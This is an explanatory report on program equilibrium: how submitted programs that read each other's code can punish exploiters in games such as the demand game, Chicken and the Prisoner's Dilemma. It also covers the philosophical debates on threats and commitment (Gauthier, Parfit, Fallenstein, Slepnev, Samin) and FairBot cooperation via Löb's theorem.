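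Fixing an action can also hurt a program. In Rock–Paper–Scissors, a program that always throws rock loses every time to a maximiser, which throws paper. A constant program that throws at random earns 0 on average. Two copies of any algorithm playing each other also average 0, so the condition allows a maximiser to be a best response to itself.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmail case in which a maximiser is exploitable for a similar reason. A researcher obtains the source code of a wealthy stock-trading AI agent and can predict perfectly what it will do. The researcher can release a computer virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper than refusing, so an agent that picks the best action in its current situation pays. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent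 that would refuse never faces the demand, because the researcher releases the virus only when confident of payment.

Causal decision theory recommends paying once the virus is out, but beforehand it recommends building an agent that refuses. The best action and the best program also differ in the demand game. Asking for 1 is the best action against "return 9", but a program that does so gives other players a reason to submit "return 9".

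The exploiters are not best responses to themselves either. If players can choose only between Fallenstein's algorithm and "return 9", their choice of program is a game with these payoffs:

| | Maximiser | Return 9 |
|---|---|---|
| **Maximiser** | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| **Return 9** | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs are ordered as in Chicken, and submitting the maximiser corresponds to swerving. Each player wants to be the only one who submits "return 9", but if both submit it, both get nothing.

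Suppose a large population contains only these two programs, which meet at random, and the more successful one spreads. If a share q of the population are maximisers, a maximiser earns 5q + (1 − q) on average and "return 9" earns 9q. These are equal at q = 1/5, and the population settles there because either program does better than the other when its share falls below this balance. Four players in five then run "return 9", so 64 per cent of encounters are between two of them, and both get nothing. The average payoff is $1.80, compared with $5 in a population of maximisers.

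## What punishment restores equilibrium, and what it costs

Unlike an unconditional maximiser, an algorithm without exploiters has to put a limit on what its opponents can earn. If s is the self-play payoff of an algorithm A, the requirement is

E(B, A) ≤ s for every program B.

A doesn't control what B does, so it can satisfy this inequality only through its own reply. Against every program other than a copy, that reply must keep the opponent's average payoff at or below s. A *punishment* is a reply, fixed in the program in advance, that lowers a deviator's payoff even if it also lowers the punisher's own.

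This still leaves A a lot of freedom. In the demand game, where two copies get 5 dollars each, a program that asks for 3 can't earn more than 3, so A can safely take the other 7. Only programs that ask for more than 5 need punishing. If A can tell that its opponent will play b, the most profitable reply that meets the requirement is the solution to

maximise u(a, b) over a, subject to u(b, a) ≤ s,

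where u(a, b) is A's payoff, u(b, a) is the opponent's, and a may be a mixed strategy. An unconditional maximiser solves the same problem without the constraint.

Many replies may satisfy the constraint. The harshest ones push the deviator's payoff as low as the game allows, and the mildest only bring it down to s.

### Punishing as hard as possible

The harshest punishment holds a deviator to the minmax value. A threat to do this to every stranger is enough to stabilise a very wide range of outcomes. Oesterheld credits Rubinstein and Tennenholtz with theorems showing this. Game theorists call such results *folk theorems*, after a result about repeated games that was widely known before anyone published it. In a repeated game, players punish a deviation in later rounds. Tennenholtz points out that programs can punish a deviation even in a game played once, because each can read the other's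 text before acting.

For two players, the theorem is as follows. A pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if

1. the players can produce it in the base game with some pair of strategies, each possibly mixed and chosen independently;
2. each player gets at least their minmax value.

Economists call payoffs that meet the second condition *individually rational*.

To prove that these conditions are sufficient, pick any pair of strategies that meets them and call it the target. Both players submit the same program, which contains the target and a minmax strategy against each player:

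1. If the other player's text differs from this one, play the minmax strategy against that player.
2. Otherwise, play this player's part in the target.

When both players submit this program, the texts match and each player gets the target payoff. If player 1 submits a different program, player 2's program plays the minmax strategy, which limits player 1 to at most v₁, the minmax value. Player 1's target payoff is at least v₁, so player 1 gains nothing by switching. The same holds for player 2.

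The conditions are also necessary. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player in a two-player game has a strategy, possibly mixed, that guarantees the minmax value whatever the other player does. A player who earned less could do better by submitting a constant program that plays this strategy, so the original pair of programs was not an equilibrium.

Like CliqueBot, the punishing program never has to predict what a deviator will do, because a minmax strategy works against every action at once.

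The theorem applies to the four games discussed so far as follows, counting only outcomes in which nobody randomises:

| Game | Minmax value | Equilibria of the base game | Outcomes that program equilibria can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Stag Hunt | 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Chicken | 1 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Demand game | 0 | 12 of 121 | 121 of 121 |

In Chicken, programs can sustain every outcome except the crash in equilibrium. In the demand game, no outcome pays less than the minmax value, so the theorem allows every pair of requests. One such algorithm asks for 2 dollars against a copy of itself and 10 against any other program. Two copies leave 6 of the 10 dollars unclaimed, yet neither player gains by switching, because a player with any other program gets nothing. Harsh punishment can therefore sustain wasteful divisions as well as fair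 ones.

### Giving in some of the time

The minmax strategy usually punishes far more than the definition requires. A player gains nothing by submitting "return 9" if it earns at most 5 dollars on average, and A can ensure this by giving in only some of the time. If A asks for 1 dollar with probability p and otherwise asks for 5, "return 9" earns 9p dollars on average, so A needs 9p ≤ 5, or p ≤ 5/9.

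The same calculation works in other games. Let x be what the exploiter earns when A gives in and y what it earns when A resists, with y ≤ s < x. Then A must choose p so that

px + (1 − p)y ≤ s, or p ≤ (s − y)/(x − y).

In the demand game, resisting leaves the exploiter with nothing, so the limit is 5 divided by the demand:

| Demand | Highest probability of giving in | Demander's average payoff | A's average payoff | A's payoff if it always gives in |
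|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5/6 (83%) | 5 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 7 | 5/7 (71%) | 5 | 2.14 | 3 |
| 8 | 5/8 (63%) | 5 | 1.25 | 2 |
| 9 | 5/9 (56%) | 5 | 0.56 | 1 |

An algorithm that always refuses these demands gets nothing from them. If A gives in at the highest permitted rate, it gets most of what a maximiser would get when the overcharge is small, and about half when it is large.

The difference is greater in Chicken, where resisting means a crash. Suppose two copies of A both swerve and get 2 each. Against a driver who always goes straight, A swerves with probability p, and the requirement is

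5p − 100(1 − p) ≤ 2.

This gives p ≤ 102/105, or about 97 per cent. Mikhail Samin got the same figure in a 2024 example where the drivers get their fair payoff of 2 by tossing a coin to decide who goes straight. A crash is so bad for the exploiter that a 3 per cent risk of one cancels the gain from going straight. In the version of Chicken used here, A gets about −1.9 on average from this policy, compared with 1 from always swerving and −100 from never swerving.

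At exactly 5/9, a player has no reason to prefer a copy of A to "return 9", since both earn $5. The definition permits such ties, but avoiding them is safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a related rule in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), and a commenter there discussed a variant with no penalty for unfair demands. The commenter objected that an opponent who gets the same payoff either way may choose the option that is worse for the other player, and that the slightest noise could change the choice. A can create a strict incentive by lowering p so that "return 9" earns $4.90, which costs A about one cent per encounter.

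Rounding can have the same effect. Tennenholtz notes that a computer can represent probabilities only to a limited precision. With eight binary digits, the nearest value below 5/9 is 142/256, and "return 9" then earns about $4.99.

Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. He illustrates it with four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Over four rounds, each player gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. If an opponent offered to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that Yudkowsky cooperated in all four, Yudkowsky would get 9 and the opponent 14. He would refuse, although 9 is more than 8, because anyone who could read the code of an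 agent that accepted this offer would always offer it the same terms. But he would accept a bargain that gave him 10 and the opponent 11, because the opponent would have got 12 from a fair one. Even in games whose payoff tables contain no such intermediate result, an algorithm can produce one on average by giving in at random.

Mild punishment requires more information than harsh punishment, because A can't calculate p without information about what the opponent will do and how much the opponent stands to gain. Against programs it can't predict, A can use the minmax strategy instead.

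### Why the response must be fixed in advance

Punishment always looks like a mistake to someone who has already met the exploiter, because nothing can then change the exploiter's program. Against "return 9", mild punishment costs A about 44 cents compared with giving in. In Chicken, mild punishment lowers A's payoff by about 2.9, and always going straight lowers it by 101. An unconditional maximiser will therefore never accept a loss in order to punish.

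Arbital's *Ultimatum Game*, an online encyclopedia article, describes the same difficulty in a game where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder that follows *evidential decision theory* judges an action by what it would indicate about the world. Once it has received an offer of one dollar, its decision can't indicate anything more about what the offer is, so it accepts. A proposer who knows this offers one dollar. A responder that follows *logical decision theory*, a family that includes updateless decision theory, can take into account that the proposer may have worked out its answer before choosing the offer.

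*Credible Threats* (2025) uses a Deterrence Game, in which player 1 first decides whether to share or grab. If player 1 shares, player 1 gets 7 and player 2 gets 13. If player 1 grabs, player 2 can accept, in which case player 1 gets 17 and player 2 gets 3, or punish, in which case both get nothing. Player 2 would therefore rather not carry out a threat to punish once player 1 has grabbed.

This game has an equilibrium in which player 2 plans to punish grabbing and player 1 therefore shares. Player 1 would get 0 instead of 7 by grabbing, and player 2 loses nothing by planning a punishment that is never carried out. But if player 1 did grab, player 2 would rather accept and get 3 than punish and get 0. The usual way to exclude such equilibria is to require *subgame perfection*, which means that each player's plan must be optimal from every point in the game onwards, including points that are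 never reached. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, player 1 grabs and player 2 accepts.

*Credible Threats* uses the players' emotions to explain how the threat of punishment could be credible. A player 2 who expected to share may be frustrated enough by a grab to prefer punishing it, and player 1 will believe the threat if they foresee this.

Code makes the threat credible without changing what the players want. If player 2 has to submit a program before the game starts and can't replace it afterwards, player 2 can't later decide to accept a grab. The program doesn't have to punish every grab. If it accepts a grab with probability 7/17 or less, grabbing earns player 1 on average no more than the 7 from sharing.

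The rules of a program game prevent programmers from intervening after they submit their programs. Since they make no further choices, subgame perfection rules out no equilibria. If a programmer could override their program after seeing the opponent's, the punishment would not be credible, because a sensible programmer would cancel it.

Readable code doesn't by itself protect an algorithm from exploitation, since an unconditional maximiser's code is just as readable. The opponent can also commit, as "return 9" shows. Because the players submit their programs at the same time, a punishment can only deter someone who expects it, so it cannot deter opponents whose choice does not depend on A.

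### Commitments other than programs

Programs are one of many ways to commit. Thomas Schelling observed in the 1950s that a player can gain by handing a decision to an agent with irreversible instructions. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a general model of such commitments, in which each player chooses a *commitment device* that selects an action in response to the other player's device.

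A device in this model responds to the other device, never to the action that device produces, which avoids a circularity. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of 500 dollars but promise to undercut any competitor's price by 50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be 50 dollars below the other. If each advertisement instead has to state a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might place, the prices are always well defined. A program that reads its opponent's text meets this condition as long as it halts.

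In one example, two people going through a divorce face a Prisoner's Dilemma and can hire lawyers. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else, including people who represent themselves. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than any alternative, and when both people hire one, they cooperate. Flexible lawyers work much like CliqueBots, but they recognise a type of lawyer instead of a text.

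Kalai and colleagues also require commitment to be voluntary. Each player must be able to play the original game without a device, and the other player's device must not react to which action the uncommitted player chooses. They prove that every finite two-player game has a voluntary set of devices whose equilibria yield all the individually rational payoffs, including those that require the players to coordinate their random choices.

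Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't cover this last group. The difference matters in a game that Kalai and colleagues call Fight-or-relinquish:

| | Fight | Relinquish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Relinquish** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

The minmax value is 2, so neither player will agree to be the one who always relinquishes. Taking turns would give each player 5 on average, but the game is played only once. If the players randomise independently, the highest equal payoff they can get is 3⅛ each, when each fights with probability 5/8. Kalai and colleagues consider a slightly larger game and find that 3⅛ is also the highest equal payoff that Tennenholtz's result allows there, compared with 5 under their own devices.

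To reach 5, the players need a fair lottery that neither can rig. Each player's device specifies a plan, such as "one fights and the other relinquishes, with equal chances", and contains a number between 0 and 1 that the player has drawn at random. The devices add the two numbers and keep the part after the decimal point. If it is at most one half, player 1 fights and player 2 relinquishes; otherwise they do the reverse. If one player draws evenly from the whole range, the result is evenly distributed whatever number the other picks, so the other cannot gain by choosing a number deliberately. If the devices specify different plans, or if either player declines to commit, both players use their minmax strategies. In this game they both fight, which holds a deviator to 2.

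In Chicken, a lottery like this would raise the self-play payoff from 2 to 3. It would also reduce A's losses from punishing, since A could then swerve for a stubborn driver up to 103 times in 105.

How well a commitment deters another player can depend on whether that player can observe it. Kalai and colleagues cite Katz and Shapiro's argument that hiring an agent in secret can't really change the equilibrium of a game. They also cite Fershtman and Kalai's reply that secret delegation can change payoffs drastically if one considers only perfect equilibria.

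### Mistakes and misreadings

In a perfect program equilibrium, nobody deviates and the punishments cost nothing. Their severity starts to matter when something goes wrong.

Suppose A plays the demand game against someone who means to ask for $5 but whose program, because of a bug, asks for $6 one time in ten. A can read the $6 in the code but can't tell that it is a mistake. If A punishes harshly, both players get nothing in those cases, and together they lose $1 per encounter on average. If A gives in with probability 5/6, they lose about 17 cents. The player with the bug still averages $5, and A averages about $4.83, compared with $4.50 under harsh punishment.

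Programs that punish every program whose text differs from their own will also punish many written by well-meaning people, such as the slightly different CliqueBot that Cooper and colleagues imagine coming from another community. Oesterheld finds that the exact-copy program defects against all four of the more flexible designs he compares it with, though those designs can all cooperate with one another. His *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) calls the exact-copy equilibrium fragile and unlikely to arise in practice.

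A milder CliqueBot would do better in such encounters. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used above, it can cooperate half the time with programs that aren't copies of it and still be a best response to itself. A defector then earns 5 half the time and 1 otherwise, an average of 3, which is also what a copy earns. When two different versions of the milder program meet, each cooperates half the time and both average 2.25, whereas two versions that always defect against non-copies would get 1 each.

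When the stranger really is a defector, a lenient program averages 0.5, while a harsh one gets 1. So lenient programs do better than harsh ones only if more than two in seven of the strangers they meet are other lenient programs.

Harsh punishment is safer when exploiters may escape detection. Suppose a CliqueBot mistakes a defector for a copy with probability m and cooperates with it. The defector earns 5m + (1 − m) on average, which stays at or below 3 as long as m is at most one half. The lenient version already cooperates with strangers as often as it can without making defection profitable, so any further cooperation by mistake makes defection pay more than 3. The gap between the self-play payoff and the minmax value limits how much a program can forgive strangers and tolerate its own errors combined. For example, a CliqueBot that mistakes a tenth of defectors for copies can cooperate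 with the strangers it does recognise at most four times in nine.

Exploiters may also be able to try again with someone else. Yudkowsky warns that a worse deal doesn't deter a buyer who can go next door and get the same offer again. If a player with "return 9" needs only one deal and can try two opponents who each give in with probability 5/9, at least one of them gives in about 80 per cent of the time, and the player earns about $7.22 on average. To bring the average back to $5, each opponent would have to give in only a third of the time. If the player has unlimited free attempts, opponents would have to refuse every time.

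All these calculations assume that A knows its opponent's payoffs. If A thinks the other driver loses 100 in a crash when the real loss is 10, it will swerve 97 per cent of the time, and a driver who always goes straight will earn about 4.6, well above the 2 that a copy gets. An opponent might be willing to reveal its payoffs if it could be sure how A would use the information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* adds devices that reveal private information only on certain conditions, and proves a folk theorem for games with private information.

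## Whether to punish an opponent who cannot be deterred

Punishing "return 9" works by giving players a reason to submit something else. But some opponents would demand 9 dollars whatever response they expected, perhaps because they never thought about the other player or their program has a bug. Refusing them costs money and does not change what they do. Fallenstein and Slepnev disagreed about whether an algorithm should refuse them anyway.

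### Fallenstein's answer to Slepnev

Fallenstein agreed that being a best response to oneself is desirable, but thought Slepnev treated it as a more decisive argument than it is. Fallenstein found the property clearly compelling for a contest between submitted programs, like the Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but it seemed less compelling for an agent that has the whole universe to reason about. If such an agent meets a program that always demands 9, taking the remaining dollar may well be right.

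The natural objection is that this gives others a motive to leave such programs around. Fallenstein imagined Clippy doing so, a stock character on LessWrong who is an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The reply to the objection depends on why Clippy left the program:

- If Clippy left it after working out how the agent reasons, the agent's policy affects whether the program is there at all. A sound algorithm should then not conclude that taking 1 maximises its payoff.
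- If Clippy did not reason about the agent, the program would be there whatever the agent's policy was, so refusing gains nothing.

Fallenstein could not formalise this argument and was especially unsure about the case where Clippy hadn't reasoned about the agent, but found the argument at least as compelling as the intuition behind Slepnev's objection.

When Clippy has reasoned about the agent, refusing seems odd because the program is already there. An updateless agent still refuses, because it follows the policy it would have chosen before seeing the program. This policy can be better even if Clippy predicts imperfectly. Suppose Clippy predicts the agent's response correctly with probability r. It leaves "return 9" if it expects the agent to give in, and otherwise asks for 5. An agent that always gives in gets 1 dollar when Clippy is right and 5 when Clippy is wrong, for an average of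 5 − 4r. An agent that always asks for 5 gets 5 dollars when Clippy is right and nothing when Clippy is wrong, for an average of 5r. Refusing is therefore better if r is more than 5/9, about 56 per cent.

With this, Fallenstein concedes most of what Slepnev wanted. In Slepnev's example, a player switches to "return 9" because the algorithm yields to it, so by Fallenstein's reasoning the algorithm should refuse to yield. But Fallenstein had originally asked for an algorithm that maximises its payoff against any opponent with a fixed strategy. "Return 9" is such an opponent, yet how often the algorithm meets it depends on how the algorithm responds to it.

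The claim that refusing gains nothing against a program left by accident is hard to apply, because the agent has to know that it was an accident. In a program game the agent sees only the text, and "return 9" is the same text whether its author studied the agent or picked a number at random. An algorithm must therefore either accept one dollar from both the careless author and the calculating one or refuse both, and which is better depends on how common each kind of author is.

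Some opponents fall between Fallenstein's two cases. A programmer may submit "return 9" because it made money elsewhere, without thinking about any particular algorithm. Nobody has predicted the agent's behaviour, but the programmer chose the program because earlier opponents gave in to it. "Return 9" spreads this way in the mixed population described earlier.

### Tournaments and single worlds

The disagreement comes from two different standpoints. People entering a tournament each choose a program and can try to anticipate what the others will choose. If everyone expects a particular entry and that entry has an exploiter, somebody will enter the exploiter. An agent in a given world, by contrast, wants to do well against whatever opponents that world contains.

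Slepnev's property concerns the most that any opponent could earn against A, even with a program that nobody would ever submit. An agent in a given world cares about its own payoff, averaged over the opponents it is likely to meet. If w(B) is the probability of meeting program B, the agent wants to maximise

the sum over all B of w(B) × E(A, B),

where E(A, B) is what A earns against B.

Fallenstein's two cases correspond to different assumptions about w. If w is fixed and all the opponents are constant programs, no algorithm can earn more than an unconditional maximiser, which earns as much as possible in each encounter. If w depends on A, a maximiser can do badly by attracting the wrong opponents. Real populations are likely to be mixed, and even a tournament will have a few entries from people who didn't consider their opponents.

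### How many opponents must be open to deterrence

Neither Fallenstein nor Slepnev quantified this. The model below is original to this report and applies the payoffs of the demand game to a mixed population.

Suppose a share s of opponents are strategic. They know A's policy, and they demand 9 only if that earns them more than the 5 dollars from an equal division. The rest are stubborn and always demand 9. A cannot tell a strategic demand from a stubborn one. It can always give in, always refuse, or give in slightly less than 5/9 of the time, which is just enough refusal to make the demand unprofitable.

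| A's policy | Payoff against a strategic opponent | Payoff against a stubborn opponent | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give in | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always refuse | 5 | 0 | 5s |
| Give in just under 5/9 of the time | 5 | About 5/9 | About 5s + (5/9)(1 − s) |

Always refusing beats always giving in when more than 1/5 of opponents are strategic. Partial refusal beats always giving in when more than about 1/10 are strategic, and it beats always refusing as long as any opponents are stubborn. If half the opponents are strategic, always giving in earns $1, always refusing earns $2.50, and partial refusal earns about $2.78.

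If fewer than one opponent in ten is strategic, A earns the most by always giving in, even though an algorithm that does so is not a best response to itself. Fallenstein's doubts about this property are justified in such a population. Once the share of strategic opponents rises above about one in ten, partial refusal earns more, because it gains 4 dollars by deterring a strategic opponent and loses only 44 cents against a stubborn one.

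Smaller demands are less worth resisting. If the opponents who demand too much ask for d dollars, the same calculation shows that full refusal pays when s is more than (10 − d)/5, and partial refusal pays at about half that share:

| Demand | A's payoff from giving in | Share needed for full refusal to pay | Share needed for partial refusal to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 80% | 40% |
| 7 | 3 | 60% | 30% |
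| 8 | 2 | 40% | 20% |
| 9 | 1 | 20% | 10% |

The answer is very different in Chicken, because resisting a stubborn driver means a crash. In Mikhail Samin's version of the game, a driver who swerves alone loses 1 instead of gaining 1. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves still gains 5, and each driver still loses 100 in a crash. The fair outcome is a coin toss to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average. Suppose strategic drivers agree to the toss if they can't gain more by going straight. If A always swerves, it gets −1 against everyone. If A always goes straight against drivers who refuse the toss, it does better than that only if more than 33 in 34 drivers are strategic. A could instead swerve against those who refuse about 97 per cent of the time, the highest rate that still deters strategic drivers from refusing. It would then do better than by always swerving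 if more than about 49 per cent of drivers are strategic. An algorithm that does well by resisting unfair demands for money could therefore do badly by applying the same principle in Chicken.

The model assumes that strategic opponents know A's policy. An opponent who wrongly expects A to give in will demand 9 dollars and counts as stubborn. The model also assumes that s is fixed. If programs that earn more become more common, full refusal would drive out stubborn programs faster than partial refusal, because it leaves them with nothing. Partial refusal leaves them with almost 5 dollars, about as much as everyone else gets from A, so they could remain common for a long time.

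### A stone marked "Threat"

In 2024, Samin took the opposite side from Fallenstein. He imagined an opponent whose behaviour is completely fixed, represented by a stone with the word "Threat" written on it. In his view, an agent should treat the stone exactly as it would treat any other threatener, even if nothing the agent does seems to affect the stone, because people will throw more stones if the agent makes an exception for them.

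He applied the same reasoning to commitments. Suppose a proposer offers 4 dollars out of 10 and has made it impossible to offer more. The responder should accept slightly less than 5/6 of the time, just as if the proposer could still change the offer. If the responder always accepted committed offers, proposers would have a reason to commit to low ones.

This is a good argument as long as someone might be throwing the stones. Samin's stone is a player in a game with known payoffs, so an agent can work out how often to give in. A literal stone gains nothing from anyone's response, so the agent would have to use the payoffs of whoever might have thrown it. If nobody could have thrown it, there is no one to deter, and refusing wastes 44 cents in the demand game or about 2.8 units in Samin's version of Chicken.

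Samin expects such losses to be rare, since other agents will see that threats gain them nothing and will stop making them. That holds for strategic opponents, but punishing accidents does not make them less common. If deterrence works perfectly, every unfair demand that still reaches the agent comes from someone who could not have been deterred, so its punishments will fail every time it uses them. The policy's benefit comes from the encounters in which the prospect of punishment kept opponents from making unfair demands.

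One could try to make an exception for genuine accidents. A commenter on Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* suggested this for a similar case, in which a man who has made himself ignore all threats is threatened by mistake. The commenter thought it better to ignore all but transparently accidental threats, since giving in to those doesn't encourage anyone to make more.

A lot depends on the word "transparently". If strategic players can disguise a deliberate demand as an accident, the exception gives them a way to exploit the agent. Suppose that a disguise works with probability f, and that A always gives in to apparent accidents. To keep the average payoff from a deliberate demand for 9 at or below 5 dollars, A can give in to the demands it recognises as deliberate with a probability of at most

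(5/9 − f)/(1 − f).

If one disguise in ten works, the limit falls from about 56 per cent to about 51 per cent. If more than 5/9 of disguises work, the exception makes demanding 9 profitable even if A refuses every demand that it recognises as deliberate.

### Gauthier and Parfit on costly dispositions

Philosophers were already debating a similar question about people. If it was rational for someone to acquire a disposition, is it still rational to act on it when doing so would harm them and do no good?

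In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that it can be rational to behave morally towards people who are disposed to do the same, even when cheating them would pay. He called this disposition *constrained maximisation*. As MacIntosh outlines the argument in *Two Gauthiers?*, having the disposition brings the highest utility one can practically attain in dealing with such people, so it is rational to acquire it. Once one has it, it is rational to act on it.

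Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, illustrates the idea with two farmers who would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. One farmer's crops ripen a week before the other's. He is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, so once he has received help, returning it would only leave him worse off. If he is the sort of person who would then refuse, his neighbour can foresee this and won't help him. A farmer who would return the help can honestly promise to do so, and both end up better off. Gauthier concludes that we should judge a way of deliberating by its overall effect on a person's life, including the opportunities it creates.

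Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, tested this kind of reasoning on threats. He imagines people who cannot deceive one another. One of them always carries out his threats, even when this harms him, and refuses to cooperate without the largest share of the proceeds. The others never knowingly act against their own interests, so they agree. The program "return 9" exploits an unconditional maximiser in the same way. Parfit's remedy is to become a *threat-ignorer*, someone who ignores threats however bad the consequences, so that nobody can gain by making them.

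He then describes two people on a desert island. One has a bomb and enslaves the other by repeatedly threatening to blow them both up. The slave becomes a threat-ignorer, and both of them can see this, so the slavery should end. But the bomb's owner forgets and makes the usual threat to get a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die.

Parfit concludes that it was rational to become a threat-ignorer but not to refuse to hand over the coconut. The forgetful threatener cannot be deterred at that moment, so Parfit's view of the refusal is close to Fallenstein's view of refusing a program that Clippy left without thinking. Chappell presented a version of the story on LessWrong and drew the same distinction between a desirable disposition and a rational action.

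Gauthier at first accepted that it was rational to refuse the coconut. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, follows Gauthier's later attempts to avoid this conclusion. In one revision, Gauthier held that a person need not stick to a disposition that has turned out to make their life worse. Parfit replied by changing the story so that the disposition had saved the threat-ignorer's life some time ago, which means that acquiring it was still beneficial on the whole. In this version, a rescue party has just landed, and the threat-ignorer will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Under the revised principle, he should still refuse and die.

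Gauthier could instead say that acting on a disposition is rational only while it remains beneficial to have. The threat-ignorer could then rationally hand over the coconut, but people could also rationally break promises in secret once they had received what they wanted, which Gauthier's theory was meant to rule out. It is hard to avoid Parfit's objection by appealing only to when a disposition is useful.

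In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier separates promises from threats in another way, by asking whether someone who carries out a commitment is better off than if they had never made it. The farmer who returns his neighbour's help passes this test, since he has had help with his own harvest. Someone who carries out a failed threat usually does not. In Gauthier's example, a farmer shares the upkeep of a lane with a neighbour and threatens to let it fall into disrepair if the neighbour stops contributing. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat would leave the farmer worse off than if he had said nothing, because he would rather maintain the lane alone than lose the use of it. Gauthier therefore withdrew his earlier defence of the rationality of deterrence.

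Gauthier makes an exception for threats that belong to a wider policy. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. Retaliation may lose money on one occasion, but it is rational if the firm is still better off than it would have been without the policy. The exception doesn't cover what he calls *apocalyptic* threats, where a single failure would lose more than the whole policy could gain.

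The result of Gauthier's test in the demand game depends on how often an agent plays. An agent that plays only once and meets "return 9" has gained nothing from its policy of refusing, so it should give in, and an opponent who can predict this has a reason to submit "return 9". If the agent instead plays 100 times and 30 of its opponents are strategic, partial refusal earns it about $189, compared with $100 from always giving in, so it can rationally refuse some of the stubborn opponents too. In Samin's version of Chicken, always going straight against drivers who do the same gains 3 for each driver it deters and loses 99 in each crash, compared with always swerving, so it does better only if it deters more than 33 drivers per crash.

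The philosophical dispute matters less to what one should do when the players are programs. David Lewis agreed with Gauthier that it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack, but denied that the retaliation itself would be rational. Gauthier replied that one cannot consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. According to Parfit, the policy succeeds through the disposition alone, and the actions that leave the agent worse off are unwelcome side effects.

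Parfit supports this with an example in which a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realises that threats are now useless. While drugged, the man burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts achieves nothing.

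In a program game, the disposition and the action are much harder to separate. The robber doesn't need to know anything about the manuscripts to be sure that threats won't work. But a player deciding whether to submit "return 9" wants to know how A will respond to it, and can find out from A's code. A commenter on Chappell's post argued similarly that an agent can't act in a certain way unless its code contains the instruction to do so, and a predictor that reads the code would have seen that instruction.

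Parfit could still call the refusal irrational, but he would have no reason to recommend a different program to a programmer who chooses only once, before the game. He notes that the ordinary self-interest theory also tells people to acquire advantageous dispositions, and that it disagrees with Gauthier's theory only about whether the resulting actions are rational. That disagreement matters for an agent that can still change its mind during the encounter, especially if others can predict whether it will.

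Parfit considers whether the islander should have adopted a less extreme disposition, such as ignoring threats except when doing so would be disastrous. He quotes Gauthier's answer that any qualification might have made the disposition less valuable beforehand. An exception for disasters would do so here, since the threat is always to blow up both the islander and the threatener.

Refusing threats at random can preserve the deterrent. Suppose the owner of the bomb values life as much as a million coconuts. If the islander refuses just over one threat in a million, threatening to blow them both up for a single coconut loses the owner more on average than it gains. For a demand worth a thousand coconuts, the islander would have to refuse about one threat in a thousand. This works only if the owner knows the islander's probability of refusing and takes such small risks seriously. It also leaves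 Parfit's question unanswered for the rare occasions when the islander's random choice is to refuse. But after an accidental threat, the islander would almost always give up a coconut and both would live.

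## How a program can tell a cooperator from an exploiter

A program that punishes exploiters and cooperates with everyone else needs a way to tell them apart. CliqueBot compares texts, so a trivial edit can make it mistake a cooperator for an exploiter. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, imagines adding a comment, which the computer ignores, to such a program. The new version behaves exactly like the old one, but their texts differ, so each defects against the other and both earn 1 instead of 3. The same happens when one player writes the program in C++ and the other in Python.

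A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of other programs to cooperate with. Barasz and colleagues find this brittle too, because the programmer has to do all the reasoning beforehand, and the program still defects against every cooperator missing from the list.

Programs with different source code can take the same action, and only the action affects the other player's payoff. But an opponent's action may depend on which program it faces, so a program has to predict how the opponent would act against it. The obvious method is to run the opponent's code, but if both programs do this, each runs the other without end. Programmers can avoid this loop by having the program search for a proof about the opponent, or by having it sometimes act without examining the opponent.

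### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if there is a proof in Peano arithmetic that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. "This program cooperates with FairBot" can be written as a statement about numbers because one can code a program's text as a number and describe its execution as a calculation.

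If everything provable in Peano arithmetic is true, FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Nobody can then earn 5 against it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Each FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that both must fail to find one and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them answered wrongly at first, as he had.

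Write □p for "p has a proof". Löb's theorem is:

If one can prove "□p implies p", then one can prove p.

By Löb's theorem, if we can prove within arithmetic that a proof of some statement would guarantee its truth, then the statement has a proof. This sounds too generous, because we would like to say that any statement with a proof is true. Critch illustrates the problem with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If we could prove within arithmetic that a proof of the hypothesis would guarantee its truth, the hypothesis would have a proof, even if it were false. So if arithmetic proves only truths, no such guarantee can be proved within it for a false statement. For FairBot, the guarantee follows from its code, which makes it cooperate when it finds a proof of cooperation.

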